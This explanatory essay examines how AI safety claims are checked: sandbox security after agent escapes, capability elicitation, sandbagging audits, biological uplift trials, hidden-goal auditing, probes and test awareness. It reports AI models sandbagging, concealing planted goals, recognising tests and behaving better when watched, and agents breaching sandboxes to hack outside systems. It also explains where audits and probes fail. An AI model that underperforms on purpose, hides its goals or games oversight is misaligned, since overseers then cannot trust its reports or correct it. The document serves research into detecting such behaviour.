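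### Simpler sandboxes and outside auditors

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes after the breach. This makes the assessor's job much easier, because a missing service can't have an unknown weakness, and an engineer can quickly check that it is gone. But agents in the sandbox can no longer install software that way, and some tests need software or internet access to be realistic. OpenAI still allows some lower-risk work to use a restricted internet service, case by case.

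Both companies are also adding more layers of protection. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But if one flaw can defeat all three layers, the chance of escape could still be 10%. OpenAI says it wants its controls to be independent for this reason. A security expert needs to judge whether they are, since two layers that look separate may share a password or a piece of software.

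Anthropic wants testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox before an evaluation, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This tests the sandbox against an attacker as skilled as the one it has to contain. An escape reveals a weakness to fix, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the sandbox is secure, because the model may have missed a weakness or found one and not reported it. OpenAI is also using its own models to attack its research systems, and plans to do so continuously because later changes can reintroduce weaknesses.

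Outside investigators have mostly studied how the agents behaved, and less whether the new sandboxes hold. METR's investigation at OpenAI excluded the company's planned fixes. Anthropic then signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected security practitioners' reactions to a broader arrangement with METR. John Strand, who owns a security company, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

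Krell's objection is strong if the auditors are supposed to find everything that has gone wrong. A small team could still check specific claims, for example by choosing sandboxes at random and trying to connect to the internet from each one. Auditors also have to check their own systems. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outside organisations. Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for the fuller review METR promised.

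Checking that a sandbox has no route to the internet is far easier than building the sandbox, and a junior engineer can do it with a list of the machines and permission to test them. Checking for known weaknesses takes a skilled security team, but the team doesn't need to be able to discover new ones. Checking that no weakness exists is no easier than building the sandbox, except for parts that can be removed or are simple enough to prove secure. For the other parts, the assessor would need to be at least as good at finding weaknesses as the agents inside, and could still miss one that they find.

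## Whether a dangerous capability is absent

Before releasing a model, developers try to find out whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. If the model writes a working exploit for a software flaw, that proves it has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the assessor may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. So the strength of a claim that a model can't do something depends on how thoroughly the assessor tried to make it succeed.

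Researchers call attempts to draw out a model's capabilities elicitation. One successful attempt shows that a model can do something, but showing that it can't means ruling out every method of elicitation. An assessor who has tried ten methods knows only the best of ten scores, and an eleventh method might produce a higher one.

### How assessors elicit a capability

Assessors usually start with prompting, which takes little effort. They word the task in several ways and add a few solved examples, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another.

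Testers then give the model tools. A model looking for a flaw in a large program may do much better if it can open files, run code and read the error messages. But the tools can fail without anyone noticing. While preparing its tests of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic found tool errors that had affected its earlier tests of another model, though correcting them changed the scores only slightly.

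If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). This helps attackers only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone breaking into a computer can try each exploit and see whether it works, but someone with 20 different laboratory protocols might need weeks to test each one.

The most demanding method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of good solutions. It can bring out skills that prompting doesn't.

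Elicitation has no obvious stopping point. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest that assessors keep improving the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for incidental reasons and more work brings little improvement. Ideally, assessors would also try every known technique that is likely to help a lot. Less effort may be enough if the worry is about unskilled attackers, who couldn't do much elicitation themselves. A reviewer can check the assessor's record of this work, but can't tell from it what a better team would have achieved.

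### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues provide a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, which developers could fill in to show that a model is incapable of doing serious harm.

It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks that risk into specific ways someone could do harm. In one, a person with some technical knowledge but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as skillfully as a junior security professional could. Developers should test at least the easiest routes to serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

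Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can grade these, since the model either finds the text or doesn't. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer also needs to find out how well untrained people and junior professionals do on the same puzzles with only an internet search.

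Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that the scores reflect the model's full ability. According to the template, the scores could understate that ability if the assessors didn't try hard enough or the model underperformed on purpose.

The puzzle scores are easy to check, but much of the rest depends on expert judgment, including whether the scores predict success against real infrastructure. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose puzzles the model does badly on. A government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the assessors have never seen. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for this. They rely on monitoring after release for kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet.

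They also give no evidence for some assumptions, including that too little effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test would understate what a model can do.

### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether assessors could detect it. They used an auditing game, in which one team plants a property in a model and another team tries to find it.

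Each team had three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging on at least one test, and the other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. The red team knew the right answers because it could switch Cedar and Oak back to full performance. It also gave some of the models harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives or changing language in the middle of an answer, to see whether they caused false alarms.

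The blue team received the five models and their results on tests of reasoning, programming, hacking, advanced science and tic-tac-toe. To win, it had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and 50% or less for each benign one, and support its accusations with clear evidence. It could compare the models with a small one that it knew to be benign.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and wasn't allowed to train the models. It classified only Oak correctly. It gave all three benign models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The rules for winning probably encouraged it to overstate its confidence.)

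Most of these mistakes came from two methods. One was reading the models' answers, with AI agents doing much of the reading. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, so nothing stood out. But an agent accused Baobab of sandbagging, partly because its score of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. The blue team also gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging because it did worse than they expected for a model of its apparent size, but Yew was the small comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

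The other method was to try many prompts and look for surprising improvements. Benign models often improved at least as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to prompts unrelated to the task. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the comparison model didn't show how much improvement was normal.

Probes gave better evidence. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and the blue team trained its probes to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

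In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it took one correct solution by a stronger model and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared Maple, but it wrongly stopped suspecting Oak, which left it with two correct answers out of five. It hadn't had time to try the method on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

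Some benign models also improved with training. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept wrongly classifying it as sandbagging. False alarms like this matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 sandbag, and a test catches 9 of them but also flags a fifth of the 990 benign models. It would flag 207 models, and only 9 of those, about 4%, would be sandbagging.

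An assessor who only wants to know whether a capability is absent can avoid much of this problem. Training on one correct solution brought Cedar and Oak up to their full performance on the tests where they were sandbagging. The assessor could therefore use the score after training without deciding whether the model had been hiding anything. If a benign model also improves, the higher score is usually the better guide, because someone misusing the model could train it too. Tic-tac-toe was an exception because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the example game.

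Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might resist training more than theirs did. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model, and the tests all had clear right answers. They had only ten models, including five from a practice game, which was too few to estimate how often each method works. The training method also needs a correct solution to train on. For a capability like inventing a new kind of weapon, there may be no such solution, and writing one would be dangerous.

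### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by testing for the harm more directly. For example, to find out whether AI models help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, researchers can give untrained people a model and see whether they do better.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used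 a harmless virus from gene therapy. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group anyone was in.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter, had no effect or more than doubled it.

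Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access could also have made success slightly less likely.

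The interval for the main outcome is wide because few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial using a one-sided 5% test would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

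That would be expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours between them, and the researchers paid them by the hour. The trial also needed staff and a fully equipped laboratory. Goemans and colleagues had already described human trials as expensive and difficult to do well.

The trial was also slow. Its last session was on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Developers had released newer models by then. A developer deciding whether to release a model in October 2026 would learn little about that model from a trial of models more than a year old.

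The trial also didn't measure the full capability of the 2025 models. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. That is realistic for novices, but more skilled users might have got more help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

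### Anthropic's verdicts on biological and chemical weapons

Developers have to decide before this kind of evidence is available. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

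In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It found it hard to determine with full confidence whether the model had crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had and applied the corresponding safeguards.

Some of the evidence on CB-2 came from automatic scoring. In one test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Its average scores were higher than those of three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had done the same task, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological weapons.

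Other evidence came from exercises that experts graded. Six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models, and three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, which Anthropic calls its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. But with only six teams, a few unusually good or bad biologists could have changed the result.

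The main evidence against CB-2 was also expert opinion. Specialists who worked with the model said it was weak at coming up with original ideas, made over-optimistic plans and recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. In a separate exercise, five teams used it to plan a biological attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan.

The model did well on the automatic test, but the conclusion that it fell short depended mostly on what a few specialists thought was missing. No score marks the point at which a model can replace a world-leading expert. Anthropic thought a model might already be able to do this in a few areas.

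Anthropic also had to judge whether the tests had brought out the model's full ability. It ran many of the tests on a version trained without the usual safeguards, and noticed that this version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions.

In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed CB-2. But it says the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for not reporting any independent assessment of these risks.

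The reviewers suspect that Anthropic gave the model too little time and computing power on the RNA task. They estimate that the people it was compared with had two to ten times the resources. The June results give this some support. Mythos 5 improved on almost every measure when Anthropic gave it longer time limits and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from. The results don't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the examples, but they show that the model's first scores weren't its limit.

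Despite its negative verdict, Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions in Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This made a mistaken verdict less dangerous, but it also stopped people from using the model for ordinary biology.

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

A developer can also act without claiming to know whether a model has a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave significant help with biological weapons, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025).

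OpenAI took a similar position on 7 August 2026. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

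It's much easier to justify saying that you can't rule out a dangerous capability than saying that it's absent. Taken literally, the first claim is true of any untested model. OpenAI's statement was informative because the company based it on several days of strong test results and on expert assessments, though it didn't publish the scores at that point. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would consequently slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its own rules required.

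Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a published test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, OpenAI then tested the model on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected, and it produced working attacks on both.

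Another engineer could confirm each of these attacks by running it, and the makers of the affected software can confirm the two new flaws. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes only a browser and an operating system in any detail. OpenAI had to decide that success on these, together with the test scores, was enough. That was still a much smaller inference than Anthropic's for CB-2, because OpenAI was generalising from what the model had done, whereas Anthropic was relying partly on what its testers had failed to get the model to do.

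Checking that a model has a dangerous capability is usually much easier than eliciting it, at least in computer security, where a competent engineer can run an exploit they couldn't have written. But showing that the capability is absent is no easier than eliciting it, because the assessor has to try everything a capable attacker might try. In practice, this takes people who are at least as good at getting results from the model as anyone likely to misuse it. For new biological weapons, it also takes some of the rare specialists the model might replace.

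## Whether a model has a hidden goal

A model has a hidden goal if it pursues something it doesn't disclose. Hidden goals are harder to test for than dangerous capabilities because a single odd answer could also be a mistake or a habit. Researchers have therefore mostly studied goals they planted themselves, in auditing games like the one on sandbagging.

### A goal planted on purpose

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these games at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave their model the goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, whether or not users want it. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people would like. Developers use reward models because people can't rate millions of answers, and they train chatbots to get high scores from them. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a chatbot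 can learn to exploit.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model in the same three stages. First, they trained it on made-up documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. Next, they trained it to act on all but five of these biases. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, although it had only read about them. This is good evidence that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of separate habits.

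In the original game, four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that the teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, did much better than the team that was denied access to the data. Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were the keys to winning.

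This game was easier than a real audit because the training data contained documents describing the biases. A team that searched for the right thing could read about them. If a goal arose by accident, there would probably be no documents explaining it.

Asking the model was much less useful. Marks and colleagues tried two ways of questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant, which produced information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Neither worked on the replica, which almost never acknowledged its biases, even when the AI interrogating it already had details of them. But its behaviour was easy to check. Anyone who suspected a bias toward recommending films could ask it about plants and see whether it recommended a documentary.

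Getting from the documentaries to the goal takes more work. An assessor who has noticed several odd habits still has to guess what they have in common, then predict a new habit and test for it. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the replica exploited many different biases, which suggests a common cause. But in the original model, the same feature mostly responded to scientific and technical text, and the researchers don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

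### AI agents as auditors

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often a method works. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that a single agent found the planted goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so the results may overstate how well they would do on a new one.

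A second agent had an easier task. Researchers told it which behaviour to look for, and it had to build a test to distinguish models with that behaviour from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs. The two tasks differ in other ways, but knowing what to look for probably accounts for much of the gap.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger set of models to practise on. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each one by training models either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two kinds of training to stop each model from confessing, which gave 56 models in all.

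An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. A real assessor would be worse off than these figures suggest, because they wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right, or whether any was.

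The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that read the models' internals helped somewhat with the easiest group, but on average they made the agent slightly worse at auditing the models that were trained more effectively not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best reproduces how hard future models will be to audit.

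They also explain why agents often failed despite having good evidence. One model got more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for a tendency to flatter the user. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. This is the generation–verification asymmetry again, but here it doesn't help the assessor much, because the assessor has to come up with the hypothesis.

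Two papers from late 2026 give reasons to be careful with such scores. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the results of automated audits can depend on the context the auditor is given. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models for their planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the model it was built from. Only 7 passed, so an auditor who found nothing in the other 6 might have been partly right. The paper's method of exposing hidden behaviour, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all 7 that passed.

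### When two models leave the same record

Suppose one model has no hidden goal, and another has one but recognises every test and behaves well until the test is over. Both pass 10,000 tests, and an assessor who has only the results can't tell them apart. Bayes' rule shows how much the assessor should learn from a clean record:

P(goal | clean) / P(no goal | clean) = P(goal) / P(no goal) × P(clean | goal) / P(clean | no goal)

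If both models are certain to pass, the last fraction is 1, and the tests should not change what the assessor believes. Seth and Sankarapu base their case against behavioural evidence on this point. Running more tests doesn't help, because the fraction stays at 1.

Real models are unlikely to recognise every test. Suppose a model with a hidden goal recognises a test with probability r, and misbehaves with probability m when it doesn't. If the tests are independent, then

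P(clean record in n tests | goal) = (1 − (1 − r)m)ⁿ

If r is 90% and m is 50%, the model has a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving, so a clean record is strong evidence against that kind of goal. If r is 99.9%, the chance is 95%, and a clean record is almost no evidence. The test results don't reveal r, so the assessor has to estimate it some other way. A cautious model could also behave well whenever it was unsure if it was being tested, which would have the same effect as a higher r.

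Models sometimes recognise tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that believing they are in a test makes models take fewer covert actions.

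Counting such remarks gives only a rough estimate of r. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses this possibility. A model can also write that it is being tested when it isn't, as Anthropic's models did while breaking into real companies' systems.

Another approach is to measure how realistic the tests are. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) compared transcripts from automated audits with real conversations and calculated a "realism win rate". A rate of about 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the average was 4.6%. When the auditor had system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, it rose to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring about this kind of cheating, but a model that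 was hiding something could still have recognised many of the more realistic tests.

### What internal evidence adds

A model that behaves the same way for two different reasons may still differ inside. The simplest tool for looking is a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

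score = w·h + b

To train the probe, researchers label examples as honest or deceptive, then choose w and b so that the deceptive ones score higher. Running the trained probe takes little compute and doesn't require a person to understand what the numbers mean.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes distinguished honest responses from strategically deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. These results are very good, but researchers had set up the scenarios and knew which responses were deceptive. Even at those rates, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe would raise about ten false alarms for each deception it caught.

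Anthropic also found in 2024 that simple probes can detect when "sleeper agents" are about to behave dangerously. Researchers trained these models to act safe until a particular trigger appears. The probes had to detect a change inside the model when it misbehaved. It's less clear what a probe should detect in a model whose goal always influences its answers. Such a model may not be lying, either. A needless film recommendation isn't a false statement, so a probe for dishonesty could miss it even if it works as intended.

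Another idea is to train a model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of one model and planted a known behaviour in each. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these versions describe its own behaviour. They hoped the adapter would also work on versions it had not been trained on.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. However, the best earlier tool scored 58.0% in the published AuditBench results, so the real lead may be very small. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

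The replica from the Marks game was harder to assess. Its answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter, compared with 2 without it, but never the goal of pleasing reward models. An assessor would still have had to work out that goal from a list of odd habits. Shenoy and colleagues also warn that the adapter often produces false reports, especially when attached to a model without any planted behaviour. Its reports are therefore useful as leads to test, but they can't support a claim that a model has no hidden goal, and a model without one would seldom get a clean report anyway.

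In October 2026, Prasanna, Tay and Westover of Redwood Research described a less direct method in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. The method is to train a weaker "student" model to imitate the suspect model's answers, and then audit the student. If the student picks up the hidden goal but isn't capable enough to conceal it, the audit reveals something about the suspect. If the student doesn't pick up the goal, the developer at least has a more capable model that it can trust. The plan fails if the student learns both the goal and how to hide it. The researchers argue for the plan but haven't tested it as a whole.

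They did test the first part, on 14 AuditBench models. When asked directly about hidden behaviour, the original models confessed in 22% of answers on average and the students in 65%, counting each student's highest rate at any point in its training. An AI auditor that read three answers, without a list of possible behaviours, identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the originals. As a control, they trained students on a model with no planted behaviour. These students almost never confessed to the behaviours being tested, except for two that they tended to claim when pressed to name a goal.

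The students seem to have learned about behaviour that their training data didn't show. One of the original models gets more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Its student was trained only on single exchanges, which can't show that pattern, but described it in over 80% of its answers to direct questions. Removing every training example that openly showed a planted behaviour also made no significant difference to confession rates. This matters because a model with a real hidden goal might act on it too rarely to leave visible examples.

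But the confession gains mostly disappeared when the student came from a different original model. Prasanna and colleagues therefore recommend using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student. An outside auditor would have to ask the developer for that version.

### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such fine-tuning changes a small part of the model's internal representations in ways that people can interpret. A goal that developed gradually during months of varied training might be spread much more widely, and there might be no earlier version of the model that clearly lacked it.

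Whether the original model already had the goal before fine-tuning matters a lot for introspection adapters. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the usual method trains an adapter to describe the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. A goal that the original model already had is not part of that change. Shenoy and colleagues tested this case with two behaviours. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was there from the start, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, still above the 0% they got without an adapter.

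The planted models also don't hide their goals in the way that worries people most. They are trained not to confess, but they don't work out when they are being watched and change their behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model does this reliably. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but this doesn't show how well the audits would detect careful sabotage.

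Some goals might be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant certain behaviours that no efficient method can detect. The theorem is about a deliberate attacker, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces behaviours that are this hard to detect.

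Some evidence suggests that auditing tools work on real models. Anthropic used its agents in its audit of Claude Opus 4 before release, and they found notable behaviours that nobody had planted. One was a tendency the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which also appears in its published account of the model. But nobody knows how much there is to find in a real model, so the agents' success rate can't be calculated.

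### What the law asks for

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now expect evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. They examine 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and say these increasingly require evidence that high-risk properties such as hidden objectives are absent. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't check it or when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

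The two laws most relevant to leading AI companies require less than this suggests. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model, and report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to undermine their controls. The law doesn't require them to show that a model has no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, but SB 53 does include civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

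Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. It doesn't mention hidden objectives, and it explicitly requires the kind of testing that Seth and Sankarapu consider inadequate. They also cite Article 14, under which people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, which is different from knowing whether the system has a hidden goal.

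Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate this. They say that a company can comply with a law through documents and its own assurances while the underlying safety claim remains hard to check, and that their concern is the difficulty of checking. That seems right, but it makes their argument more about what companies and regulators conclude from the evidence than about what the laws demand. A company can run every test the law requires and report the results truthfully, but it would be a mistake to treat those results as proof that the model has no hidden goal.

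Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for other claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. Defenders of testing would rely on it more widely. They argue that aviation and medicine also depend on tests and safety arguments that yield probabilities, and that people accept the remaining risk. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nobody has a comparable understanding of how advanced AI systems fail.

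AuditBench gives defenders of behavioural evaluations a better argument. Its best tools used only what the models wrote, and did better than tools that read the models' internals. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if behavioural evaluations routinely caught hidden objectives before release. AuditBench doesn't meet that condition, because its models don't adapt to being tested, but it counts against assuming that internal evidence is always better. Developers can also monitor a model and restrict its access to try to limit what it could do if it had a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this is useful but say it answers a different question.

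They propose that developers voluntarily let outside evaluators check three kinds of internal evidence. The first is a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95. The second is an experiment that changes parts of the model to see whether they cause the behaviour. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They think outside evaluators could already check probes, and run smaller versions of the experiment, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It isn't yet practical to run the full experiment on the largest models, or to make a comparison that needs access to the model from before its safety training. They acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass such checks, but hope that this is harder with three kinds of evidence than with one.

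But the proposal only covers claims that an evaluator can test on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses to help make biological weapons". It doesn't cover "the model has no hidden goal", because nobody can write examples for every possible goal. Internal evidence, like behavioural evidence, can't easily show that a goal is absent, because a probe that finds nothing may have been designed to detect the wrong thing.

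Checking a specific suspicion about a model is much easier than coming up with it. Someone with modest technical skill can test whether a model favours Russia or recommends too many films, but judging whether several such habits amount to a goal takes an expert. Verifying that a model has no hidden goal is at least as hard as finding every goal it might have, and no level of skill is currently known to be enough. To make a plausible case that there is none, an assessor needs access to the model's internals and training data, and preferably to its earlier versions. The assessor must also disguise tests well enough that the model doesn't recognise them.

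## Whether research judgment is sound

Anyone looking for a hidden goal has to decide which suspicions to pursue, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Researchers often call this skill research taste. AI developers hope to hand much of their safety research over to AI systems, as Leike proposed in 2022. They would then be relying on those systems to make sound research decisions.

How hard it is to check research judgment depends largely on whether the research is outcome-gradable, meaning that its success can be measured by a score on held-out data (data the researcher hasn't used to develop the method). Building a more accurate spam filter is outcome-gradable, but deciding what can be inferred about a larger model from an experiment on a small one is not.

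### Research that a score can grade

One problem whose solutions can be graded by their results is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a problem developers expect to face later, when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the training problem to a team of AI agents.

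They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (M − W) / (S − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy. S is the strong student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. M is the student's accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher by the method the researcher is testing. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on the correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 70% has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

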